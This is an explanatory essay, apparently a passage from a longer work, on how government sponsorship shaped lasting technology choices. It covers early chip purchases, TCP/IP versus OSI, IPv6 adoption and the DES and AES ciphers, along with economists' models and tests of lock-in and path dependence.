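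The economist John Tilton published the best-known figures on this early market in 1971, in *International Diffusion of Technology*. His figure for the government's share includes chips for space equipment as well as weapons.

| Year | US chip output ($ million) | Average price ($) | Government share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 50.00 | 100 |
| 1963 | 16 | 31.60 | 94 |
| 1964 | 41 | 18.50 | 85 |
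| 1965 | 79 | 8.33 | 72 |
| 1966 | 148 | 5.05 | 53 |
| 1967 | 228 | 3.32 | 43 |
| 1968 | 312 | 2.33 | 37 |

Dividing the value of output by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. On these figures, the price fell by roughly 23 per cent each time the total number of chips ever made doubled. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of learning, because the chips changed and competition also pushed prices down.

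The government's share fell because other buyers arrived. Its own purchases still rose, from $4 million in 1962 to about $115 million in 1968. Over the same period private purchases went from nothing to nearly $200 million, overtaking the government's in 1967. Most of the fall in price had happened by 1965, when the government still bought nearly three-quarters of the output.

Private buyers had good reasons to wait before adopting chips. IBM built its System/360 computers, announced in 1964, with small modules of separate transistors because it considered chips too new to depend on. Paying $50 for a chip to save weight made sense in a missile or spacecraft but not in an office computer. Without Minuteman and Apollo, manufacturers would have had to find other customers willing to pay high prices, or finance the early losses themselves. Chips would probably still have succeeded, perhaps several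 years later.

Companies also took risks. In 1964 Fairchild began selling some chips to commercial customers for less than they cost to make, expecting larger sales to bring the cost down. General Electric had made a similar bet the year before by selling reactors at a fixed price. Fairchild's costs fell, but those of nuclear power stations rose.

The silicon chip has lasted much longer than its first makers' lead. Fairchild declined after many of its best engineers left, some to found Intel in 1968. By 1986 Japanese companies were selling more semiconductors than American ones, though the Americans later recovered.

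### Choosing a research agenda and buying a product early

A sponsor that chooses a research agenda has to guess which method will work. The services guessed badly about how to make electronics smaller, even though they understood the problem. Their mistakes did little lasting harm, partly because three services backed different ideas and partly because private companies could pursue their own. A single agency that controlled all the research money might have kept micro-modules going much longer.

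An early buyer can wait until somebody has made a device that works. It then needs to know only whether the device meets its requirements, and its orders pay for the experience that makes later devices cheaper. This worked very well for chips because the military wanted much the same things that civilian customers would later want, including small size and reliability. Once prices fell, the same factories could supply both. Purchases by video game players later supported the development of graphics processors in a similar way, and AI researchers then adopted them.

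Early purchases can also favour a design that suits few other customers. The Air Force paid for machine tools that could cut the most complicated aircraft parts, which most workshops did not make. It funded the research at MIT and then bought the resulting machines before ordinary firms had shown that they wanted them. Rickover's submarine programme had done much the same with light-water reactors.

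The later effects depended on how easily buyers could choose an alternative. A power company that wanted a different reactor needed a manufacturer, a fuel supply and a regulator prepared to license it, whereas a workshop that wanted a simpler machine tool could order one from Japan by the late 1970s.

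## Internet protocols and encryption standards, 1969 to the present

Two computers can exchange data only if they follow the same rules, known as a protocol. To keep the data secret, they also need the same cipher, a method of scrambling data with a key. In the 1970s the US government sponsored standards of both kinds. The internet's protocols, TCP/IP, grew out of military research and are still used almost everywhere. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) helped to shape, was the leading civilian cipher for about 25 years, but the government has since retired it.

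### How TCP/IP works

Telephone networks in the 1960s reserved a circuit for each call. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently proposed an alternative called packet switching. In this method, a computer splits a message into small packets, the network carries them separately, and the receiving computer puts them back together. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, in 1969.

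ARPA then paid for packet networks that used radio and satellites. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) explains that the ARPANET's own protocol, NCP, was inadequate for these, so researchers began work in 1973 on one that could link them all. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design in 1974, which later became two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet a numerical address, which machines called routers use to pass it towards its destination. IP does not guarantee delivery. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end, which number the data, acknowledge what they receive and resend what went missing. Because the routers do so little, IP can run over almost any link, including an unreliable military radio.

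The idea of sending each packet independently owed much to Louis Pouzin, who ran a French research network called Cyclades. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, Cerf and Pouzin submitted a protocol of this kind to the international telecommunications standards committee in 1975. The committee's telephone engineers rejected it as too risky and untested. Telephone monopolies and IBM preferred "virtual circuits", which imitated a telephone call and suited their existing businesses. France withdrew Pouzin's funding over the next three years, while Cerf went to work for ARPA. The American military became the idea's most reliable sponsor, although the idea did not depend on the United States.

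### The switch of 1 January 1983

By 1981 the Defense Department had made TCP/IP the standard for all its packet networks. ARPA told the organisations on the ARPANET, which had about 200 computers, to stop using NCP by 1 January 1983.

Postel's plan includes a rough estimate of how awkward a partial switch would be. Computers that used only NCP could not communicate directly with those that used only TCP, so a few machines had to relay messages between them. He estimated the relays' work by multiplying the number of computers in one group by the number in the other. An even split of the 200 computers would have given 100 times 100, or 10,000. He expected most of them to run both protocols for a while, which would keep the peak at 3,825, in September 1982.

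ARPA could set a deadline because it paid for the network. It turned NCP off for a day in mid-1982 as a warning. Some sites finished switching months late, but NCP soon disappeared. ARPA also paid programmers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, including the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. Many universities therefore received the protocols with their operating systems.

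### Washington orders a move to OSI

Few people in 1983 expected the rest of the world to adopt TCP/IP. The official candidate was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that the International Organization for Standardization had begun developing in 1977 at the suggestion of the British computer industry. Its supporters wanted computers from different makers to work together, which would weaken IBM and the telephone monopolies.

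OSI divided communication into seven layers, from the physical cable at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top, so that separate committees could work on each. Any interested party could take part, including companies that OSI threatened, such as IBM, whose delegates steered the discussions to suit their employer. Computer engineers wanted independent packets and telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the standards included both and became larger and more complicated.

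The American government supported OSI too. The National Research Council (1985) described a new OSI protocol that drew partly on TCP but was incompatible with it, and recommended that the Defense Department move to OSI. The department agreed. In 1988 the Department of Commerce issued a purchasing rule for all federal agencies, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP. From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify OSI protocols when they bought network equipment.

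The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) allowed agencies "for the indefinite future" to buy other protocols alongside OSI, and agency heads could grant waivers. An agency could therefore meet the requirement to buy OSI software and still do its work with TCP/IP.

As TCP/IP kept spreading, the government convened a panel to reconsider its requirement to specify OSI. Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, welcomed the panel's draft, which recommended treating the internet engineers' standards as equal to those of the official international bodies. The Department of Commerce dropped the requirement in May 1995, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995). The government had sponsored TCP/IP and then tried for a decade to replace it, without success.

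### Why the official standard lost

The simplest reason TCP/IP prevailed over OSI is that TCP/IP software existed and worked. A company that needed to connect different makes of computer in the late 1980s could install it, while many OSI products were late or incomplete. In 1989 the engineer Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk in Europe called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Internet engineers tested protocols before standardising them, a principle David Clark summed up in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code".

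TCP/IP was also cheaper, because anyone could implement it for free, while equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told IEEE Spectrum that OSI was more complete and more elaborate but expensive, and asked which a company's head of computing would choose.

Noel Chiappa, who worked on the internet protocols, argues in *Fwd* (2013) that accounts of OSI's failure dwell too much on committees. He calls TCP/IP's head start in users "really a Big Deal", because a bigger network lets each user reach more people, an advantage economists call a network effect. However, the head start was small at first. Postel expected only about 250 computers at the changeover to TCP/IP, and the internet's government-subsidised backbone carried no commercial traffic until 1992. In the mid-1980s, most businesses had not yet chosen between the two. If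 OSI products had been ready then, government purchasing might have given OSI the larger network.

Private firms also helped turn a research protocol into products that companies could buy. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco with meeting the demand from large organisations that were connecting their networks.

The winning side was less open than OSI in one respect. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Andrew Sullivan summarises the historian Andrew Russell's argument that the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. OSI's committees had to satisfy dozens of rivals. Marconi's opponents had faced a similar problem in 1903, but they were negotiating over access to a working network, while OSI's committees still had to design theirs.

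### Four billion addresses

Addresses in IPv4, the version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, are 32 bits long, which allows 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses. Cerf has recalled that engineers argued for a year over 32 bits, 128 bits and variable lengths. He ended the argument in 1977 by choosing 32 bits, which he thought was enough for an experiment.

By 1992 engineers could see that the internet would run out of addresses. The leaders of their standards body recommended considering an Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocol with addresses of up to 160 bits, and the members revolted. IEEE Spectrum attributes the revolt to prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker, who sat on one of the body's governing committees at the time, calls that account a gross mischaracterisation. He writes in *Fwd* (Crocker, 2013) that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it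 before the members had finished comparing the candidates.

The engineers specified a successor to IPv4, called IPv6, in the mid-1990s and revised it in 1998. Its 128-bit format allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses. But a computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. An operator that adopts IPv6 must therefore keep IPv4 running or pay for equipment that translates between the two. Early adopters bore these costs and gained little, because almost everyone they wanted to reach was still on IPv4.

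Operators also had an alternative in network address translation, which lets many devices share one public IPv4 address, as the phones and computers in a home usually do. Bug.hr's *Je li napokon IPv6 preuzeo dominaciju na internetu?* gives this as one reason operators delayed adopting IPv6, along with its lack of useful new features. The global pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011, but the internet kept growing.

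IPv6 carried about 1 per cent of internet traffic in 2013. On 28 March 2026 it reached 50.1 per cent of Google's users, passing half for the first time. Jacobs reports in *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time* that the share then moved between 45 and 50 per cent. The Asia-Pacific address registry, APNIC, put the figure lower, at 43 per cent of users, and the network company Cloudflare put it at about 40 per cent of traffic. Root.cz's *Google hlásí 50 % uživatelů přistupujících po IPv6* gives about 86 per cent for France and 9 per cent for Slovakia, so government or company decisions can evidently speed up adoption.

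Even these figures understate how much the internet still depends on IPv4, because most people with an IPv6 address also use IPv4. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* finds IPv6 on only a little more than half of the website hosts it covers. As long as many sites lack IPv6, an internet provider can't drop IPv4 without cutting its customers off from those sites.

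Staying on IPv4 costs each user a modest amount. Amazon has charged half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address since 2024, or about $44 a year. That may persuade a company with thousands of addresses to switch to IPv6, but few households will notice it.

### How IBM and the NSA made DES

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It received nothing suitable and asked again in 1974. IBM, which had been developing ciphers for cash machines, submitted a design based on an earlier cipher, Lucifer.

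DES scrambles data 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds controlled by a secret key. In each round, small tables called S-boxes replace groups of bits with others. The tables have no simple mathematical pattern, and most of the cipher's strength depends on them.

The Bureau had little expertise in ciphers, so it asked the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, to assess the design. One version of Lucifer had used a 128-bit key, but DES uses only 56 bits. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits and IBM wanted 64, and they compromised. The S-boxes also changed, and IBM would not explain how it had chosen them. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. A Senate committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key but had not tampered with the design.

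The National Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. Banks soon began using it for cash machines and transfers, partly because a federal standard meant they didn't need to evaluate ciphers themselves.

### The argument over 56 bits

Anyone can attack a cipher by trying every key. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. Shortening the key from 64 bits to 56 therefore made the search 256 times easier.

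Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University objected before the Bureau adopted the standard. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), they described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every key in about 20 hours and find the right one in half that time on average. They estimated its cost at $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. Officials replied that such a machine would cost far more and that nobody could build it for years.

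In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. It was about one-eleventh as fast as the one Diffie and Hellman had described and cost about one-eightieth as much. The table shows how long it would have needed to try every possible key at various key lengths.

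| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (the usual American export limit in the early 1990s) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits (the NSA's preference for DES) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits (IBM's preference for DES) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits (the shortest AES key) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

A longer key would have cost little in 1977, so DES is a clearer case of a lost alternative than the light-water reactor. The Soviet standard cipher, GOST, had a similar structure to DES but a 256-bit key. This suggests that the short American key reflected the NSA's interests more than any technical limit. Lucifer also had a longer key than DES, but reviving it would not have been the answer, because researchers later found it weaker against other kinds of attack.

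### What DES gave academic researchers

Before the 1970s, governments did most serious work on ciphers in secret. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) gave university researchers a complete published design that an intelligence agency had approved. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier says it did more than anything else to encourage research on how to break ciphers.

The most important result came around 1990, when the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. This method looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. It broke several other ciphers easily but worked surprisingly badly against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had known of the method by 1974, chosen the S-boxes to resist it, and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The secret changes that critics had feared had made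 the cipher stronger. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published another method, linear cryptanalysis, which worked somewhat better on DES but still required an impractical amount of data.

DES therefore set much of the field's research agenda, including the tests that any later cipher would have to pass. But it left open the problem of how strangers can agree on a secret key over a public line, which Diffie and Hellman addressed in their best-known work.

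### The contest that replaced it

In the mid-1980s the NSA proposed replacing DES with ciphers of its own design whose workings would stay secret. Banks had already invested in DES equipment and objected, and the National Bureau of Standards renewed DES in 1988.

NIST took the opposite approach in 1997, when it announced an open contest for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their designs and give up royalties if they won. Fifteen ciphers from twelve countries qualified, and for two years their designers and other researchers tried to break them. Many entrants had learned cryptography by working on DES. Biham helped design one of the five finalists, and Coppersmith helped design another.

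In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher that the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen had designed to resist differential and linear cryptanalysis. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard in November 2001, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Two years later the NSA approved it for secret government information. Foreign governments and companies had less reason to suspect a cipher that two Belgians had designed and many independent experts had attacked, which probably helped it spread.

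The old cipher took much longer to disappear. Many organisations had moved to triple-DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. When all the keys are the same, triple-DES gives the same result as ordinary DES, so new equipment could work with old. NIST withdrew DES itself in 2005 but allowed triple-DES to continue. The 64-bit blocks of triple-DES became a weakness as people encrypted larger amounts of data, and NIST stopped approving it for new encryption at the end of 2023, almost 47 years after DES was adopted. Agencies may still use it to decrypt old files.

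### Weak encryption for export

The United States treated encryption as a munition until 1996. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export some products, but generally only with keys of 40 bits or less. Browser makers therefore produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the weak version in eight days, using spare time on other people's computers.

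In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) counts cryptography as one of three cases in which the American government tried to stop firms and researchers from spreading a maturing technology abroad. Cryptography was hard to contain. Vermeer argues that governments find nonphysical things much harder to control than physical ones, and a cipher is a set of instructions that anyone can print in a book. The government relaxed most of its export limits in January 2000.

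But websites had to serve foreign browsers, so their software included the weak options, and many administrators never removed them. In 2015, fifteen years after the export rule ended, researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone interfering with a connection could trick both sides into using export-grade keys. The study behind Logjam, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian and colleagues, 2015), found that its method worked on about 7 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular. The rule was meant to weaken foreigners' security, but it also left Americans exposed, and the NSA's own website was among those open to FREAK.

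### Why the cipher was easier to replace

When a browser connects to a secure website, each side lists the ciphers it can use and they pick one. Two computers could therefore start using AES as soon as both had it, without waiting for anyone else, much as two radio stations could change to short waves in the 1920s. An internet address, by contrast, has to work for every router along the route and for the computer at the other end. But these cipher lists also let the export-grade options survive, because keeping an old cipher did a website no harm until somebody attacked it.

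Users also had a stronger reason to leave DES than to leave IPv4. After July 1998, no bank could claim that a 56-bit key was safe. The shortage of IPv4 addresses had no similar turning point, because address sharing let networks keep using IPv4 at a gradually rising cost.

Government orders helped establish standards only under certain conditions. Federal adoption established DES in 1977, when there was a working design and no rival with many users. The order to buy OSI products came before those products were ready, when a competitor was already established. ARPA's 1983 order succeeded, but it covered only a few hundred computers on a network that ARPA paid for. No single organization pays for the whole internet today, so none can set a date for turning off IPv4.

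## Economists' models of lock-in and the tests of them, 1983 to the present

Internet users have stayed with IPv4 for decades after engineers designed its successor. Since the early 1980s, economists have built formal models of how users get stuck this way, and of how a few early purchases can decide which technology they get stuck with. Critics reply that markets rarely stay with an inferior technology, because somebody can usually make money by promoting a better one. Much of the evidence from private markets supports the critics. But few tests have covered government-funded technologies, such as light-water reactors, and the results may not apply to them.

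### How Arthur's model works

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall considered an industry in which each firm's costs fall as it grows. He saw that one firm would eventually take the whole market, but he could not predict which, only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". In his 1983 paper, Arthur found a way to calculate each firm's odds of winning the market.

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each permanently adopts whichever technology has the higher payoff for them at that moment. A technology's payoff rises with the number of people who have already adopted it. Half the buyers, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Nobody can predict the order in which they arrive, because it depends on what Arthur calls "historical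 small events", such as when each old machine breaks down.

Suppose an R-type buyer would get 10 from technology A and 8 from B if no one had yet adopted either, and an S-type would get the reverse. Each adoption adds 0.1 to that technology's payoff for later buyers. At first, R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so A's lead follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with each purchase as if decided by a coin toss.

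An S-type prefers B by 2, and a lead of 20 adoptions for A offsets that preference. Once A leads by more than 20, S-types choose A as well, and its lead then grows with every purchase. If B gets more than 20 ahead, R-types switch to B in the same way. The random walk therefore ends when either technology leads by 21. Arthur calls these end points absorbing barriers.

If A leads by *d*, it wins with probability (21 + *d*)/42. From an even start, each technology wins half the time, after an average of 441 purchases. Now suppose a sponsor buys some units of A before the ordinary buyers arrive.

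| Units of A bought by the sponsor | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 31/42, or about 74% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 21 | 100% |

Ten early purchases matter a great deal, even in a market that may grow to millions of buyers, but making the very first purchase hardly matters.

### Arthur's four conclusions

Arthur concludes that a market with increasing returns can be inefficient, inflexible and unpredictable, and that small events can have lasting effects.

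Even an observer who knows every payoff can only give odds on which technology will win the market. Small events have lasting effects because the order of the early buyers decides the winner and later buyers do not reverse it. If technologies instead become less attractive as more people adopt them, buyers turn to whichever is behind, and in Arthur's model each ends up with about half the market whatever the order of arrival.

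Inflexibility means that a small subsidy stops working once a technology has won. Suppose B has won and leads by 121 units. Even R-types, who naturally prefer A, would get 10.1 more from B. To interest them in A again, a sponsor would have to buy 101 units of it or offer the next R-type a subsidy of more than 10.1. When the market was even, buying ten units of A was enough to give it about a three-in-four chance of winning. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it at the outset. He also warns that the eventual value of a new technology is hard to judge.

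The example with R-types and S-types does not show inefficiency, because neither technology is better overall. In 1989 Arthur showed it with different payoffs, which Puffert reproduces. All buyers are alike, so chance does not affect the result. A gives the first buyer 10 and B gives 4, but A's payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's rises by 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer also chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

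Arthur's 1989 paper became one of the most influential in its field. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, reports that it has over 13,000 citations. Arthur had been cautious about how widely his results applied. In 1983 he noted that two technologies could share the market if learning eventually ran out and their payoffs levelled off. He also wrote that nobody had yet shown whether the theory described any part of the real economy.

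Arthur deliberately left out anyone who could influence the contest, so the sponsor in the table is an addition to his model. This sponsor buys only once, whereas the navy kept ordering reactors for years and the Air Force paid to develop machine tools as well as buying them. The model shows how strongly early purchases can affect a market, but not how a sponsor decides what to buy or how its rivals respond.

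### Why a careful planner can also choose wrongly

The buyers in Arthur's model know what each technology would give them when they choose. But people often have to use a new technology to find this out, like a gambler trying slot machines. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan 1991) models this as a bandit problem in which a central planner makes every choice. The planner wants the best total result over time, so trying an unfamiliar technology can be worthwhile even if it will probably do worse today.

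Suppose an established technology works half the time. A new one is equally likely to be good, working 60 per cent of the time, or bad, working 30 per cent of the time. The planner tries the new technology and it fails three times in a row. The chance that it is good has fallen from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent, so a planner who wants to avoid further failures may reasonably give up on it. Yet a good technology would fail its first three trials about 6 per cent of the time. If the planner abandons a good technology in this way, nobody learns anything more about it, so the mistake isn't discovered.

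Cowan finds that a central planner can still do better on average than separate buyers. A private buyer who tries something new bears the full cost if it fails, while everyone else learns from the result for free, so private buyers experiment too little. But even under central control, one technology comes to dominate, and it may not be the best. The Atomic Energy Commission could therefore have dropped a good reactor design even if its trials had been perfectly fair.

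### The argument over QWERTY

David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard repeated a claim that typists who switched to the Dvorak layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. The claim came from US Navy tests during the Second World War. The reported increase in output was about 74 per cent (Library of Congress, 2023).

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) attacked this evidence. August Dvorak, who designed the rival layout, was working for the navy as an efficiency expert and apparently helped oversee the tests. In 1956 the General Services Administration, which bought the US government's office equipment, had Earle Strong compare the keyboards. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists who switched to Dvorak needed 100 hours of practice to regain their old speed. Strong then gave equally good QWERTY typists extra training on their own keyboard while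 the Dvorak group continued training, and he found no advantage for Dvorak.

Strong needed the second group to separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the training, because practice makes people faster on any keyboard.

Even if Dvorak were 5 per cent faster, a typist who spent 100 hours relearning would need about 2,000 hours of typing, or roughly a year of full-time work, to make up the time. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters have accused them of leaving out awkward facts about Strong. But doubts about Strong's trial would not make the navy's tests more reliable.

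David's explanation of how QWERTY won has held up better than his evidence that it was a bad choice. Liebowitz and Margolis answered his point about typing schools by arguing that makers of other typewriters could have trained typists themselves. Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

Computers have since made Dvorak much easier to get, because users can change the layout in a settings menu, but few do. Experienced typists would still have to relearn how to type. Beginners wouldn't, so if the benefit were large, one would expect many more of them to choose Dvorak.

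### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis then broadened their attack from the keyboard to the theory, arguing in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that economists were using "path dependence" to mean three different things.

| Degree | What it means | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but does no harm | Driving on the right |
| Second | An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time | IPv4's 32-bit addresses |
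| Third | People make or keep a bad choice although a better one is known and worth its cost | Britain's small coal wagons |

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two milder degrees of path dependence are common. Only the third is a market failure that someone could have corrected, and they argue that it should be rare because whoever corrects it can usually profit.

Arthur's 1989 payoffs illustrate their reasoning. If 100 people buy in turn, with payoffs updated after every ten buyers, they get a total of 1,450 if all choose A or 1,750 if all choose B. Suppose a firm owns B. It could pay the first ten buyers slightly more than 6 each to choose B over A, and the next ten slightly more than 3 each, for a total of about 90. B would then need almost no further help, and the firm could recover the money by charging later buyers. A firm that owned A could offer subsidies too, but it would have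 less to gain.

Liebowitz and Margolis also ask why anyone in Arthur's model would buy early, when waiting brings a higher payoff. Arthur had answered this in 1983 by assuming that buyers cannot do without a working machine. Their point about ownership is more serious, because patents often let firms profit from a technology's later success.

The firm still has to know that B will improve faster than A. If nobody knows, Liebowitz and Margolis count the result as second-degree and do not consider it inefficient in any meaningful sense. That standard is sensible for judging whether someone made an avoidable mistake, but a better technology may still have been lost. Cowan's argument about reactors mostly concerns this kind of loss, since engineers in the 1950s could not tell which design would prove cheapest.

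The 56-bit DES key comes closer to a third-degree error, because critics had pointed out its weakness before the government adopted it. But the weakness that harmed users probably suited the NSA. Puffert notes that the three degrees leave out how gains are divided between winners and losers. When a state sponsors a technology, that division may be the main reason it chooses that technology.

He considers the coal wagons a strong candidate for the third degree, because replacing them would have brought large savings. But nobody has worked out whether those savings would have exceeded the cost of changing the laws that protected the wagons' owners, so the case does not fully meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

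### Betamax and VHS

Liebowitz and Margolis's main example of a market correcting itself is the home video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. People could exchange tapes only if their machines used the same format, so the early lead should have been valuable.

JVC's VHS format used a larger cassette than Sony's Betamax and so could record for longer. In the summer of 1977 the American company RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, long enough for a football game. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines in the United States, cut its price to $996, just below RCA's $1,000, but within months VHS was outselling Betamax. By 1983 Betamax had only 12 per cent of the world market, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

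Arthur tentatively suggested that the market might have chosen the inferior format, because many people believed Betamax gave a better picture. Liebowitz and Margolis cite technical experts and consumer magazines that found little difference in picture quality. Betamax led early but lost to VHS, which had a feature that buyers wanted.

But the outcome may still have been path dependent. Puffert describes research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and shops increasingly supported VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. Betamax's short recording time was also temporary, since later tapes could hold five hours. If Sony had offered longer tapes from the start, increasing returns might have favoured Betamax.

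### David's reply

David answered in 2000 that his critics had misunderstood his purpose. He said he had wanted to bring history into economics, and that inefficiency was only one possible result of path dependence.

He also objected to Liebowitz and Margolis's comparison of path dependence with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, fixed rules turn a tiny difference at the start into a very different result, but in a path-dependent process, chance events along the way can also change the result. For example, the random walk in Arthur's model starts from the same point every time and can still end at either barrier.

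David is right that a process can be path dependent without being inefficient. But his 1985 article said that competition had led the typewriter industry to standardise on "the wrong system", so his critics had some reason to read it as a claim about inefficiency. Puffert thinks they gave that phrase too much weight, since it was a small part of David's argument.

Much of this disagreement is about what the theory is for. David wanted to explain why a technology won, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis wanted to know whether a government could have done better by stepping in. Someone can accept David's account of QWERTY and still see no reason for a government to replace the layout.

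### How often pioneers fail

Individual cases cannot show how often an early lead lasts. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had mostly used surveys of surviving companies, which left out pioneers that had gone out of business and let successful companies describe themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead identified the first seller in each category from publications of the time.

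They found that 47 per cent of the pioneers had failed. The pioneers had an average market share of 10 per cent and led the market in only 11 per cent of categories. Of the companies that led during a product's early growth, only 8 per cent had failed, and their average share was 28 per cent. These companies had entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

The video recorder fits this pattern. The American company Ampex demonstrated the first commercially viable machine in 1956 and sold it to broadcasters. Ampex doubted it could sell many to households and let Sony use its patents for that market.

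An early winner is the first to bring a technology into large-scale use, so it is more like Golder and Tellis's early leaders than their pioneers. Their findings are therefore weaker evidence against lasting early advantages than the 47 per cent figure suggests. But they are not strong evidence for such advantages either, because a company that leads a growing market has usually already shown that it can make and sell a good product, and the same abilities may explain why it survives.

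The study also tracks companies rather than designs, so a count of failed pioneers would not show whether their technology lasted. General Electric and Westinghouse lost much of their position in reactors while the light-water design remained dominant, and Fairchild declined while the silicon chip spread widely.

A 2007 mathematical model by Christian Borgs and colleagues, cited in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, may explain why being first matters in some markets and not others. In the model, newcomers tend to join whatever is already popular, but the options also differ in quality. Depending on how quality is distributed, the earliest option keeps its advantage, better options overtake it, or the gains keep going to new options. An early lead should therefore be safest where later entrants are not much better.

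### Laboratory and online experiments

Experiments can test for lock-in by starting the same market many times, which historical studies cannot do. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had small groups repeatedly choose between two platforms, each worth more to a participant if the right other people joined it. In some sessions, everyone started on the worse platform because it was available first. When the better one appeared, the groups switched to it.

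This is good evidence that an early start alone is not enough to trap people who can see a better option. But the conditions favoured switching. A few people can coordinate more easily than millions, the participants had no equipment to replace, and a wrong choice mattered little because another round soon followed. They could also compare the two platforms directly, which power companies could not do with reactors in the 1960s.

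Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a much larger experiment on a music website, with more than 14,000 participants and 48 songs by little-known bands. They divided many of the participants into eight groups, whose members could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. All the groups started with the same songs and no downloads, so each was a separate run of the same process.

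Different songs became popular in different groups, as Arthur's theory would predict. But the best songs, as measured by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Early luck mattered most for the songs in between. The experiment tested imitation rather than compatibility, because listeners did not need to own the same songs as anyone else.

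### What the tests imply for state-sponsored technologies

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no good evidence of lock-in to inferior technologies in private markets, but added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." Studies of consumer brands, music downloads and small laboratory groups provide little evidence about nonmarket contexts.

The main reason some economists expect markets to correct themselves is weaker when a state sponsors the technology. A firm that promotes a technology at a loss has to recover the money from later buyers, so it has good reason to choose something those buyers will want. A government does not need to recover its money and may care about something else, as the US Navy did when it chose a reactor for submarines. Economists who have modelled sponsorship find that when only one of two technologies has a sponsor, the sponsored one can win even if it is inferior.

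In the example with R-types and S-types, a firm backing B could make the odds even again by matching the sponsor's ten purchases of A with ten purchases of B. But if the sponsor were a government that could buy hundreds of units, the firm might not be able to afford to match it. The firm would also have to act early, since each purchase has less effect once A is locked in.

Another difficulty is that people can profit from promoting a better alternative only if they know about it, and governments often classify the information they would need. For example, secrecy about the DES S-boxes kept outside researchers from properly judging that part of the cipher for years.

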